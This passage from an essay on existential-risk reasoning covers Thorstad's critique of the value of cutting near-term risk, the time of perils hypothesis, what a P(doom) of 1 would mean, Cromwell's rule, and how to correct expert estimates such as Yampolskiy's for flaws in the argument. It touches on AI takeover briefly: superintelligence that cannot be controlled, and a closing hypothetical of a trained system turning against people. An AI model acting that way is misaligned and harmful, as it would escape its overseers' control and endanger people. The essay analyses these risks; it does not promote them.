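The multiplication works only if the 10⁻⁸ is subtracted from the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. If the risk per century is constant, it has to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long. Many people who make this kind of argument put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so it would have to fall to about a hundred-thousandth of that level and stay there. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to reduce the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over the risk in later centuries.

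Thorstad is right that the reduction is larger than it looks, but his calculation assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard instead halves every century, a humanity that survives this century has about an 84% chance of surviving all the others. Taking 10⁻⁸ off this century's risk alone would then add 0.84 × 10⁻⁸ to the chance of lasting the full billion years, and Bostrom's answer would be nearly right. Cumulative risk is a fine measure as long as one states the later hazards, but Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. Thorstad calculates that if the hazard stays at 20% per century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's example falls from 10¹⁶ to about four billion.

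### What cutting this century's risk is worth

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses the same mathematics and begins with a simple model taken from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the hazard is r in every century. The only catastrophe is extinction, after which there is no more value.

Let V be the expected value of the whole future, as it looks at the start of a century. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving the century. If it does, it gains v and starts the next century with exactly the same prospects as before, which are again worth V. So

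V = (1 − r) × (v + V)

and solving for V gives V = v(1 − r)/r. With a hazard of 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries. With a hazard of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting any later century. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. What humanity gets by surviving it is this century's value plus the rest of the future, v + V, which works out at v/r. The gain in expected value is therefore

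(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value gained by halving this century's risk doesn't depend on r. If r is 20%, halving it for this century adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, which is a gain of half a century's value. If r is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but the future is worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value, because the risk would return to r in the next century.

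In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, and it weakens the case if we compare equal reductions in percentage points. Taking one point off a hazard of 20% is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a hazard of 2%.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that are more favorable to the pessimist. If the second century is worth four times as much as the first, the third nine times as much, and so on, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v at a hazard of 20%, but 49,950v at 0.2%, so growth raises the value far more for the optimist. If every century is instead worth the same, but the risk falls by a tenth in all of them, the reduction is worth only five-ninths of a century's value at a hazard of 20%.

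The value of a century is still large, since it includes the lives of everyone alive now. Thorstad says his argument does little to challenge work that is worth doing for their sake. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because of the people who might live later.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best reply for the pessimist is that the hazard is high now but will soon be very low. This is the time of perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan imagined that civilisations on many worlds discover powers great enough to destroy them, and that some learn to limit their use of these powers and survive, while others perish.

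If that is our situation, surviving this century can be worth much more. Suppose the hazard is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, which was worth 0.1v under a constant hazard, is worth 16v by Thorstad's formula if the perils last two centuries, 2.8v if they last ten, and 0.1v again if they last fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, she should do nearly anything to survive until then. If it will last all year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

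In *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), Thorstad set out the assumptions the hypothesis needs. In the versions behind the very large estimates, existential risk is 10% to 20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years. The first assumption makes the other two harder to defend, because people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will presumably be more powerful.

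A good chance of survival doesn't require all of these assumptions. If the hazard starts at one in six and halves every century, it takes more than thirteen centuries to fall by a factor of 10,000, yet humanity still has a 70% chance of surviving indefinitely. But the pessimist does need a reason for the hazard to keep falling, or to stay very low once it has fallen.

People have offered several reasons why risk might fall in later centuries. Aird, drawing on Ord, suggests that institutions founded now could keep reducing risk for centuries, and that the number of new dangers may be limited because technology may reach a ceiling. Some people hope that settling other planets would protect us. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence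 in control of the Earth.

Thorstad thinks Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is among the best. As societies grow richer, they gain less from each further increase in consumption and have more to lose, so it makes sense for them to spend a larger share of their wealth on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most pessimists are worried about technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but in practice every country would rather leave the expense to others.

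*High risk, low reward* sets AI aside in a footnote. That is a large omission, because many people who believe in the time of perils expect AI to end that period. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, argues that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things", and thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state.

A report by the research group Rethink Priorities breaks this version into 18 premises. People must build an aligned AI that can deal with dangers such as engineered pandemics and keep them under control indefinitely, though the AI might instead speed up the development of other dangerous technologies. Humanity must not destroy itself by some other means before the AI arrives. The future must also turn out to be good, which it might not if, say, farmed animals continue to suffer on a huge scale. If each of the 18 premises were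 90% likely and they were all independent, the chance of all being true would be about 15%. Rethink Priorities doesn't make this calculation or give probabilities for the premises, and it allows that some may be unnecessary. But it thinks a low credence in the whole story is reasonable, and warns that anyone who relies on the story alone may be letting probabilities below 1% decide what they do.

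The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, so Thorstad can't dismiss the time of perils by showing that it is probably false. The numbers in Thorstad's own model support this. If the perils last two centuries and the hazard then falls to 0.01% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. Someone who gives that scenario a credence of 1%, and otherwise expects a constant hazard of 20%, should value the reduction at about 1.7v. Nearly all of that value comes from the time of perils scenario. If her credence is one in 100,000, the scenario adds almost nothing.

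Thorstad answers that nobody is entitled to the 1% without an argument. There are countless detailed stories about the distant future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities, since they can't all be true. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell responded in the comments that the time of perils is far more credible than that, and that his 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. Yetter-Chappell seems to be right about how expected value works, but Thorstad is right that this doesn't justify the 1%. They still disagree about how likely the hazard is to fall, which neither of them has measured.

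A reader of Yetter-Chappell's essay raised a different objection. Giving a very long future even a 10% chance requires believing that the hazard in some distant century will be almost nil, which can seem as overconfident as dismissing the time of perils. The reader withdrew the objection after working out that the hazard doesn't have to halve every century. It can fall much more slowly, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century, as in the third row of the table. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually, but its chance of lasting N centuries falls so slowly that, if we ignore the heat death, the average length of its future is infinite.

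## What a probability of 1 would say, tested on heat death

A list of P(doom) figures can be misread as a scale of danger. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* lists estimates from less than 0.01%, given by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.999999%, given by Roman Yampolskiy. If higher numbers meant greater dangers, a P(doom) of 1 would mean the greatest danger possible, and heat death would be the obvious example. Nothing could survive it, and few predictions about the distant future are safer. But people who know this don't worry about it, and they don't seem to be making a mistake.

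"P(doom) = 1" could mean any of these:

- Doom is certain to happen by a stated date.
- Doom would be as bad as anything could be.
- Doom will happen at some time or other.

The probability of doom doesn't measure its severity, which is how much would be lost if it happened. It is practically certain that somebody in London will catch a cold this winter, but little would be lost. Yampolskiy's P(doom) is about as close to 1 as anybody's, yet he considers some outcomes worse than extinction. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, he describes "suffering risks", in which people survive and wish they hadn't.

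If any end of humanity counts as doom, the probability that it eventually happens is close to 1 for optimists and pessimists alike. A P(doom) of 1 is therefore useful only if it means that doom is certain by a stated date.

The table compares heat death with three other cases. The 10% is Hubinger's lower limit for the next decade, and the figures for the pandemic and the asteroid are invented. Attainable value is the value of everything humanity could still achieve within the limits of physics.

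| Case | Probability | Share of attainable value lost | Date | Can action change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat death | near 1 | none | perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ years from now | no |
| AI catastrophe | 10% | nearly all | by 2036 | yes |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | 20% | little, if civilisation recovers | this century | yes |
| Asteroid that nobody can stop | near 1 | nearly all | next year | no |

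Heat death and the asteroid have the same probability, and nobody can prevent either, but only the asteroid would deprive humanity of anything it could otherwise have had. Multiplying each probability by the share lost gives an expected loss of zero for heat death, about a tenth of humanity's future for AI, and nearly all of it for the asteroid. A weakness of the third column is that it makes the pandemic look like a small loss. The pandemic would kill about 830 million people, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would not call that small.

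Yampolskiy thinks people can still avoid the outcome, so his figure belongs in a different row from the asteroid. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that if everyone agreed with him, they would build narrow AI systems for particular problems and leave general superintelligence alone. "Not doing things is very easy," he added, but people can't prevent the heat death by choosing not to build something.

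### Certain events and Greaves's formula

Heat death counts as zero lost value because, by then, nobody could have had anything more. Greaves's formula can also give zero, but for a different reason, which causes problems in other cases.

Under the formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a fraction α of what immediate extinction would destroy. If you already give C a probability of 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so E(C) equals E(now) and the loss is zero.

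It helps to see how the loss disappears as an event becomes more certain. If p is the probability of C, the expected value now is an average over the futures with C and the futures without it:

E(now) = p × E(C) + (1 − p) × E(not C)

Subtracting E(C) from both sides gives

E(now) − E(C) = (1 − p) × (E(not C) − E(C))

As p approaches 1, the right side shrinks toward zero, unless the futures without C are worth enormously more than those with C. At p = 1 the loss is zero, but the threshold is still above zero as long as people have anything left to lose. An event that somebody is certain of therefore can't be an existential catastrophe for that person.

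That verdict is right for heat death but plainly wrong for the asteroid. Suppose humanity's future would be worth 100 without the impact, the year before the impact is worth 0.001, and immediate extinction is worth 0. If astronomers are 99.9% sure of the impact, the expected value of the future is about 0.101. Conditioning on the impact reduces it to 0.001, a loss of 99%, so the impact is an existential catastrophe. If the astronomers then become completely certain, the expected value is already 0.001 and conditioning changes nothing, so the impact no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it is just as deadly.

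Greaves raises this difficulty herself, with the example of a dictatorship that takes control in 2010 and that everyone knows to be permanent. In 2023, people's probabilities already reflect the takeover, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes the expected value. This seems to imply, absurdly, that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe.

One of her replies is that whether an event counts depends on the time from which we judge it. To decide whether the takeover *was* a catastrophe, we should use the probabilities that the evidence supported before it happened. The same reply works for the asteroid if we judge it from a time before anyone had calculated its orbit.

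Greaves also compares the difficulty to the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Scientists usually think that a theory gains support when it explains something they already knew. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But if they were already certain of the oddity, conditioning on it could not have raised the probability of the theory. Greaves argues that this problem must have an answer, since old evidence obviously does support theories, and that a similar answer, whatever it is, should work for old catastrophes.

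This seems reasonable, but it causes a problem when applied to earlier dates. Someone in 1840 who thought that humanity might well live forever would have had to lower their expectations for the future a great deal on learning about heat death. Judged from 1840, heat death could be an existential catastrophe, so the formula does not exclude it at every date. Greaves's original reason for excluding it, that humanity would have lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, is better.

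### Should anyone be certain?

The verdict on the asteroid is different at a credence of 99.9% than at 1, so it matters whether anybody should have a credence of exactly 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought nobody should, except in logic and mathematics. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

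The main reason for the rule is that someone who is certain can't learn otherwise. Let H be a hypothesis and E some new evidence. If P(H) is 1, then P(not H) is 0, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = (P(E | H) × 1) / (P(E | H) × 1 + P(E | not H) × 0) = 1

If H has a prior probability of 1, the evidence cancels out of Bayes' theorem, however strongly it points against H. If the evidence is impossible under H, the fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Someone who was certain that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2036, and who is still alive on 1 January 2037, can't use the theorem to work out what to believe next.

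In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and proposes removing 0 and 1 from probability theory. He converts probabilities into odds by dividing the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 become odds of 1, 9 and infinity. Taking logarithms gives a scale in decibels on which equal distances represent equal amounts of evidence. On that scale, 0.502 and 0.503 are almost in the same place, while 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 decibels apart. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and reaching 1 takes infinitely strong evidence.

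Yudkowsky admits that removing 1 would upset probability theorists, because much of the theory assumes that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and somebody would have to derive those results again without it. He answers that a real die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so even "it will come up between 1 and 6" isn't certain. That is a good reason not to be certain about dice, but not much of a reason to remove 1 from the mathematics, where we still want to assign probability 1 to the statement that the die either comes up between 1 and 6 or doesn't.

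Philosophers defend a narrower principle called regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it as a rule that a credence in anything logically consistent should be above 0, so only logical truths should have a credence of 1. One argument for regularity is that somebody certain of heat death should see nothing wrong with a bet in which she wins nothing if she is right and loses her house if she is wrong. She would be risking a loss with no chance of gain, though critics question how bad that is, since the loss isn't guaranteed.

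Another argument for the rule is that we should be able to confirm any hypothesis that might be true, and no evidence can raise a credence of 0. But the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) points out that confirming a hypothesis requires much more than a credence above 0. A credence of one in 10¹⁰⁰ obeys the rule, but in practice nobody could collect enough evidence to raise it to 50%.

There are also serious objections to regularity. When you learn something by conditioning on it, your credence that it is false falls to 0, so ordinary learning violates regularity. Defenders can switch to Richard Jeffrey's more general method of revising credences, under which evidence need not make anything certain. Infinitely many possibilities are harder to deal with. Suppose you know nothing about how biased a coin is and spread your credence evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. Your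 credence that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, but your credence that it is exactly 0.5 is 0. Yet the coin may well be fair, and nothing seems wrong with your credences.

Timothy Williamson's 2007 objection uses a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss comes up heads. The probability that every toss from the second onwards comes up heads should also be x, since that too is an endless run of fair tosses. Requiring the first toss to be heads as well halves that probability, so x = x/2 and x must be 0, even though an endless run of heads is logically possible. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, defends this kind of argument against technical objections. Some philosophers instead give such events an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Easwaran, in *Regularity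 and hyperreal credences*, argues that this popular solution results from mistakes.

Survival under a constant hazard works like the endless coin. In that model, the probability that humanity eventually ends is exactly 1. Someone using the model should still have a credence below 1, because the hazard might fall. The philosophers' objections depend on infinitely many tosses or infinitely fine distinctions, so they don't justify certainty about a particular danger in a particular century.

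### When the argument itself may be wrong

One can easily avoid a credence of exactly 1 by writing 99.999999% instead, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust figures like that as well. They were writing about very small probabilities, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, but their reasoning also applies to probabilities very close to 1.

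When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is the probability on the supposition that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the last two gives one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

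One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though these were mostly rounding or copying errors. To make P(A) easier to judge, Ord and colleagues split it into the probabilities that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model applies the theory adequately to the case, and that the calculations are correct. Someone who is 99% sure of each should be about 97% sure of the argument.

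Yampolskiy's figure is a good test. When the host of Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy* asked whether 99.99% within a hundred years was right, he replied, "Keep adding nines." He argues that people are investing heavily in AI and will soon build superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to control it. He compares a superintelligence that stays safe for ever to a perpetual motion machine, and thinks both are impossible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that we would have to write the most complex software in history without any bugs on the first attempt, and that it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

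Suppose his argument is 99% likely to be sound, and that doom has even odds if it isn't. Then

0.99 × 0.99999999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

so the argument supports a P(doom) of at most 99.5%. To justify 99.999999% with the same even odds, he would have to believe that there are no more than two chances in a hundred million that his argument is flawed. Hardly any argument about how a new technology will behave over the next century deserves that much confidence. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't supply it, because physicists have tested the laws that rule out perpetual motion since the nineteenth century, and nobody has tested a superintelligence. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a system doing something its makers didn't intend to its killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's abilities. He may be right, but someone could reasonably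 put the chance that he is wrong on this one point well above 1%.

When the host asked why the figure wasn't 100%, he said that his argument might contain a mistake, and that there was a tiny chance people would decide to build only narrow AI. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the figure, because if there is even a 1% chance that people don't build superintelligence for the next hundred years, and not building it would keep them safe from it, his P(doom) can't be above 99%. The figure is easier to defend as the probability of doom given that somebody builds superintelligence.

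Yampolskiy said he adds nines because he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his. Ord and colleagues agree that independent arguments help. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But arguments for AI doom are rarely independent, because most assume that people will build superintelligence and won't be able to correct it. A new danger also doesn't always add a nine. If humanity has a one in 10,000 chance of surviving all the dangers he has counted so far, another danger must be 90% likely to kill us by itself to reduce that chance to one in 100,000. A danger with a 10% chance of killing us would only raise his estimate from 99.99% to 99.991%.

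Hardly anyone would find a 99.5% chance of doom reassuring, but the difference between 99.5% and 99.999999% matters to somebody deciding whether to work on the problem. Doubling a 0.5% chance of survival would save about 41 million lives in expectation, out of 8.3 billion. Doubling a chance of one in a hundred million would save 83.

The same test applies to optimists. LeCun put the risk at less than 0.01%, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. If his reasons are 99% likely to be sound, and there is a 10% chance of doom if they are not, his P(doom) should be about 0.11%, more than ten times his upper limit. Marc Andreessen's 0% becomes 0.1%. Figures in the middle change far less proportionally. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 10% stays at 10%, and it rises only to 10.4% if the chance of doom when the argument fails is 50%.

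### How certain is heat death?

The prediction of heat death also rests on an argument. Energy can do work only when there is a difference to use, such as a difference in temperature. A steam engine runs because its boiler is hotter than its surroundings, and it would stop if everything were at the same temperature, however much heat there was. The second law of thermodynamics implies that in a closed system these differences tend to even out. In 1852 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that usable energy is constantly lost in this way and that the Earth would one day be unfit for people. Hermann von Helmholtz extended the idea to the whole universe in 1854, as *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) recounts.

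Kelvin's forecast for the sun is also a warning that adequate thermodynamics can give a wrong answer when the model it is applied to is wrong. In 1862 he calculated how long the sun could have been shining, and concluded that people could not expect its light for many million years more unless it had an unknown source of energy. It did have one, nuclear fusion, and should keep shining for billions of years.

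The modern timetable is much longer. Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating at the rate astronomers infer today, then in a little over two trillion years nobody in our part of the universe will be able to detect any galaxy outside our local supercluster. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and black holes last far longer. Black holes lose energy very slowly, and their lifetimes grow with the cube of their mass. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) gives a lifetime of about 13.8 billion years for a black hole of 500 million tonnes. Scaling up from that, one as heavy as the sun lasts around 10⁶⁶ years, and one a hundred billion times heavier lasts around 10⁹⁹, which is where dates such as 10¹⁰⁰ years come from.

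In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue for ever on a finite supply of energy. As the universe cools, living things could think more and more slowly, use less energy for each thought and hibernate for longer and longer periods. For example, if every thought uses half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many thoughts use in total only twice the energy of the first.

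Krauss and Starkman replied in 2000 that this can't work. If the acceleration continues, it keeps all of space very slightly warm. Life can't run colder than that without refrigerators, which use energy, so a being of a given complexity has to use energy at some minimum rate. Any civilisation can collect only a finite amount, so it eventually runs out. Hibernation delays this, but the sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and every clock eventually fails. A computer whose steps are all reversible might use almost no energy, but a mind with a finite memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasing them gives off heat. Krauss and Starkman conclude that every civilisation can have only a finite amount of conscious life, though possibly an enormous amount.

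Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that consciousness is a kind of computation and that no exotic effects of gravity would make endless life possible. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* accepts the conclusion and holds that an eternal civilisation is impossible even in principle. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) agrees that Dyson's original scheme fails in an accelerating universe, but argues that he saved its central idea by replacing digital computers with analogue ones. The case against endless life is therefore strong but not a proof, so the credence that humanity will end some day should be slightly below 1.

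The credence in heat death itself should be lower, because the universe could end in another way. Its fate depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) describes a confusing number of rival models, in most of which life eventually dies out. If dark energy grew strong enough, it would tear everything apart in a Big Rip. If it became attractive, the universe would stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch.

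The Big Crunch has recently become more plausible. Two large sky surveys, the Dark Energy Survey (DES) and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), have found signs that dark energy changes over time, whereas the standard model treats it as constant. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) puts the combined evidence at 4.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a deviation that large about once in 37,000 attempts. That figure isn't the probability that dark energy is constant. By the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, the chance of an overlooked fault in the measurements or the model is much greater than one in 37,000.

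Luu and colleagues fit the data with a model in which dark energy has two parts. One is an extremely light particle, whose energy now accelerates the universe's expansion but is gradually decreasing. The other is a constant that may be negative, in which case it pulls the universe back together once the first part has faded. With the best-fitting values, the universe stops expanding about 11 billion years from now, when distances between galaxies are about 1.7 times what they are today. It collapses about 9 billion years later, after a total lifespan of 33.3 billion years, of which 13.8 billion have passed. Luu and colleagues stress that a wide range of values fits the data and that the observations still need checking.

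The question was still open in October 2026. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* lists three possibilities in light of the DESI results. Dark energy may recover its strength, fade almost to nothing while staying positive, or turn negative and cause a Big Crunch. Only a universe that keeps expanding and cooling without being torn apart ends in heat death as physicists usually picture it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we are 80% sure of the cosmology that leads to heat death, and that if it is wrong there is a 10% chance that heat death happens anyway. Our credence in heat death should then be

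0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%

If humanity still has a 99% chance of ending at some time when that cosmology is wrong, our credence that it ends is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 99.8%

The second figure is higher because humanity also dies out under nearly all the rival theories. The "near 1" in the table is therefore better supported as the probability of some kind of end than of heat death in particular. A Big Crunch would also come sooner, in about 20 billion years rather than about 10¹⁰⁰, but that gives no one a reason to change their P(doom) for 2036.

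The small remaining credence in endless life can have a large effect on expected value. Suppose a future ending in heat death is worth 100, an endless one is worth ten million, and the endless one has a probability of 0.01%. The expected value is then about 1,100, and conditioning on heat death reduces it to 100, a loss of about 91%. Heat death is then an existential catastrophe by Greaves's formula with α at 90%, because the tiny chance of endless life supplies most of the expected value. Someone who accepts those numbers should not put "none" in the table for the value lost. If Krauss and Starkman are right, no endless future was ever attainable, and "none" is correct.

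## What kind of probability a one-off catastrophe can have

Cosmologists who predict heat death can support their prediction with measurements of distant galaxies and well-tested laws of physics. Hubinger had no comparable evidence for his estimate of a 10% risk over the next decade. It is unclear whether anything could prove that estimate wrong. Humanity's survival to 2037 would not, because a 10% risk leaves a 90% probability of survival.

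The answer depends on whether a probability is a frequency in past cases, an objective chance in the world, the degree to which evidence supports a claim, or a person's degree of confidence. Under each reading, something different would make "10% by 2036" true.

### Frequencies and records

A frequency is the proportion of similar cases in which something happened. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone who doubted him could check the same records, but there are no such records for civilisations that built superintelligence.

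We can still use records to estimate how likely some disasters are, even if no human has lived through one. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose that impacts with ten times the energy are roughly an eighth as frequent. If an impact of some size happens once a year, one with a million times the energy should happen about once in 260,000 years. Scientists can then use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate that impacts big enough to seriously disrupt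 photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years, which is a probability of about 1 in 150,000 per century.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a different record to put a limit on all natural dangers together, including any that nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes threaten the species at the same rate μ (mu) every year, the probability of lasting t years is

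S(t) = e^(−μt)

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they consider a rate that high almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have had a 10% chance, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the same 10% standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. That works out at about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risks.

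These figures are upper limits, and a much lower rate would fit the record even better.

An obvious objection is that anyone who looks back will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous nature is. Suppose an intelligent species always needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Then every species able to date its fossils has lasted at least that long, and it can learn nothing about the risk from having done so.

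Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that science probably doesn't take a fixed amount of time to develop. If a species can develop it early by luck and extinction rates are high, most species that develop it will have done so early, because the slower ones died out first. For example, if the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year and species would need a million years on average to develop science, the few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years and look back on a short history. Our history is long, which is hard to reconcile with a high extinction rate. When they corrected for the bias on this assumption, the limit rose only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

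The bias remains severe if early science is almost impossible, but they think that assumption is too strong. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (They give 1 in 200 million, but the formula gives the lower probability, which slightly helps their argument.) Explaining our long history by such luck requires early science to be even less likely than that. Yet people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to have been flexible. Other species also provide a check. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year.

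The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that time. For newer dangers, the same formula gives a much weaker limit. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and a risk of about 2.8% a year would have given us a 10% chance of surviving them. The standard that produced the 1 in 87,000 therefore excludes only rates higher than that, or above about 25% a decade. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so our survival so far sets no limit on the risk from one.

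### Which past cases?

Applying a frequency to a new case requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which the frequency comes. The choice matters even for asteroids. The 1 in 150,000 figure is for a typical century. If astronomers had tracked every large asteroid nearby and found none on course for the Earth, a typical century would be the wrong comparison for this century.

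Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, though they add that this is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is good enough for business. Political events are harder, and they quote Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could compare this to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anybody can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

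The frequency of extinction depends heavily on the reference class chosen for AI. If AI is one more new technology, there are many thousands of earlier cases, and none caused human extinction. If it is a more capable competitor, the closest cases may be the other human species that met *Homo sapiens*. All of them are extinct, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably caused some of those extinctions. There are good objections to both classes. Most technologies can't pursue a goal by themselves, as AI might, and Neanderthals couldn't shape how *Homo sapiens* developed, as people may be able to shape AI.

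The usual reply is that every forecast has to pick a reference class. Someone who says that AI extinction is too far-fetched to worry about has probably picked one too, such as new technologies or failed prophecies of doom, without saying so. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander starts from the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world, but notes that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so counting technologies gives him only a starting point. Cosmos Institute itself cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, because you have to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before you can assign it a number.

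This reply works against anyone who says that a unique event can't have a probability. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the choice of reference class can move the answer from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A 20% change would be a nuisance, but with a range that wide the frequency adds very little information. As a frequency, "10% by 2036" is neither true nor false until somebody names the class, and then the number mostly reflects which class they chose.

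### Chances

A chance is a feature of the world, like the probability that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour, so a single event can have one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 is 10%, it is 10% regardless of what anyone believes or how few similar cases there have been.

It is hard to say what gives the event that chance. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the present state of every particle already settles whether humanity survives 2036. The chance is then 0 or 1, and any figure in between is wrong.

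Greaves doubts that these are the only chances there are. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads in a legitimate sense, even if a physicist who knew every detail of the toss could predict the result. She suggests that the best theories of political behaviour might recognise similar chances. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and he could have been right even in a deterministic universe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use his figure to compare human dangers with natural ones. If one in a thousand nuclear wars caused extinction, a one-third chance of war would give a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, over four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, but their point requires only a small number.

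Chances at this level can also be high without anyone knowing. Suppose a company trains a superintelligence by a method that looks safe but will make it turn against people. Using that method raises the chance of catastrophe, even if everyone at the company feels reassured.

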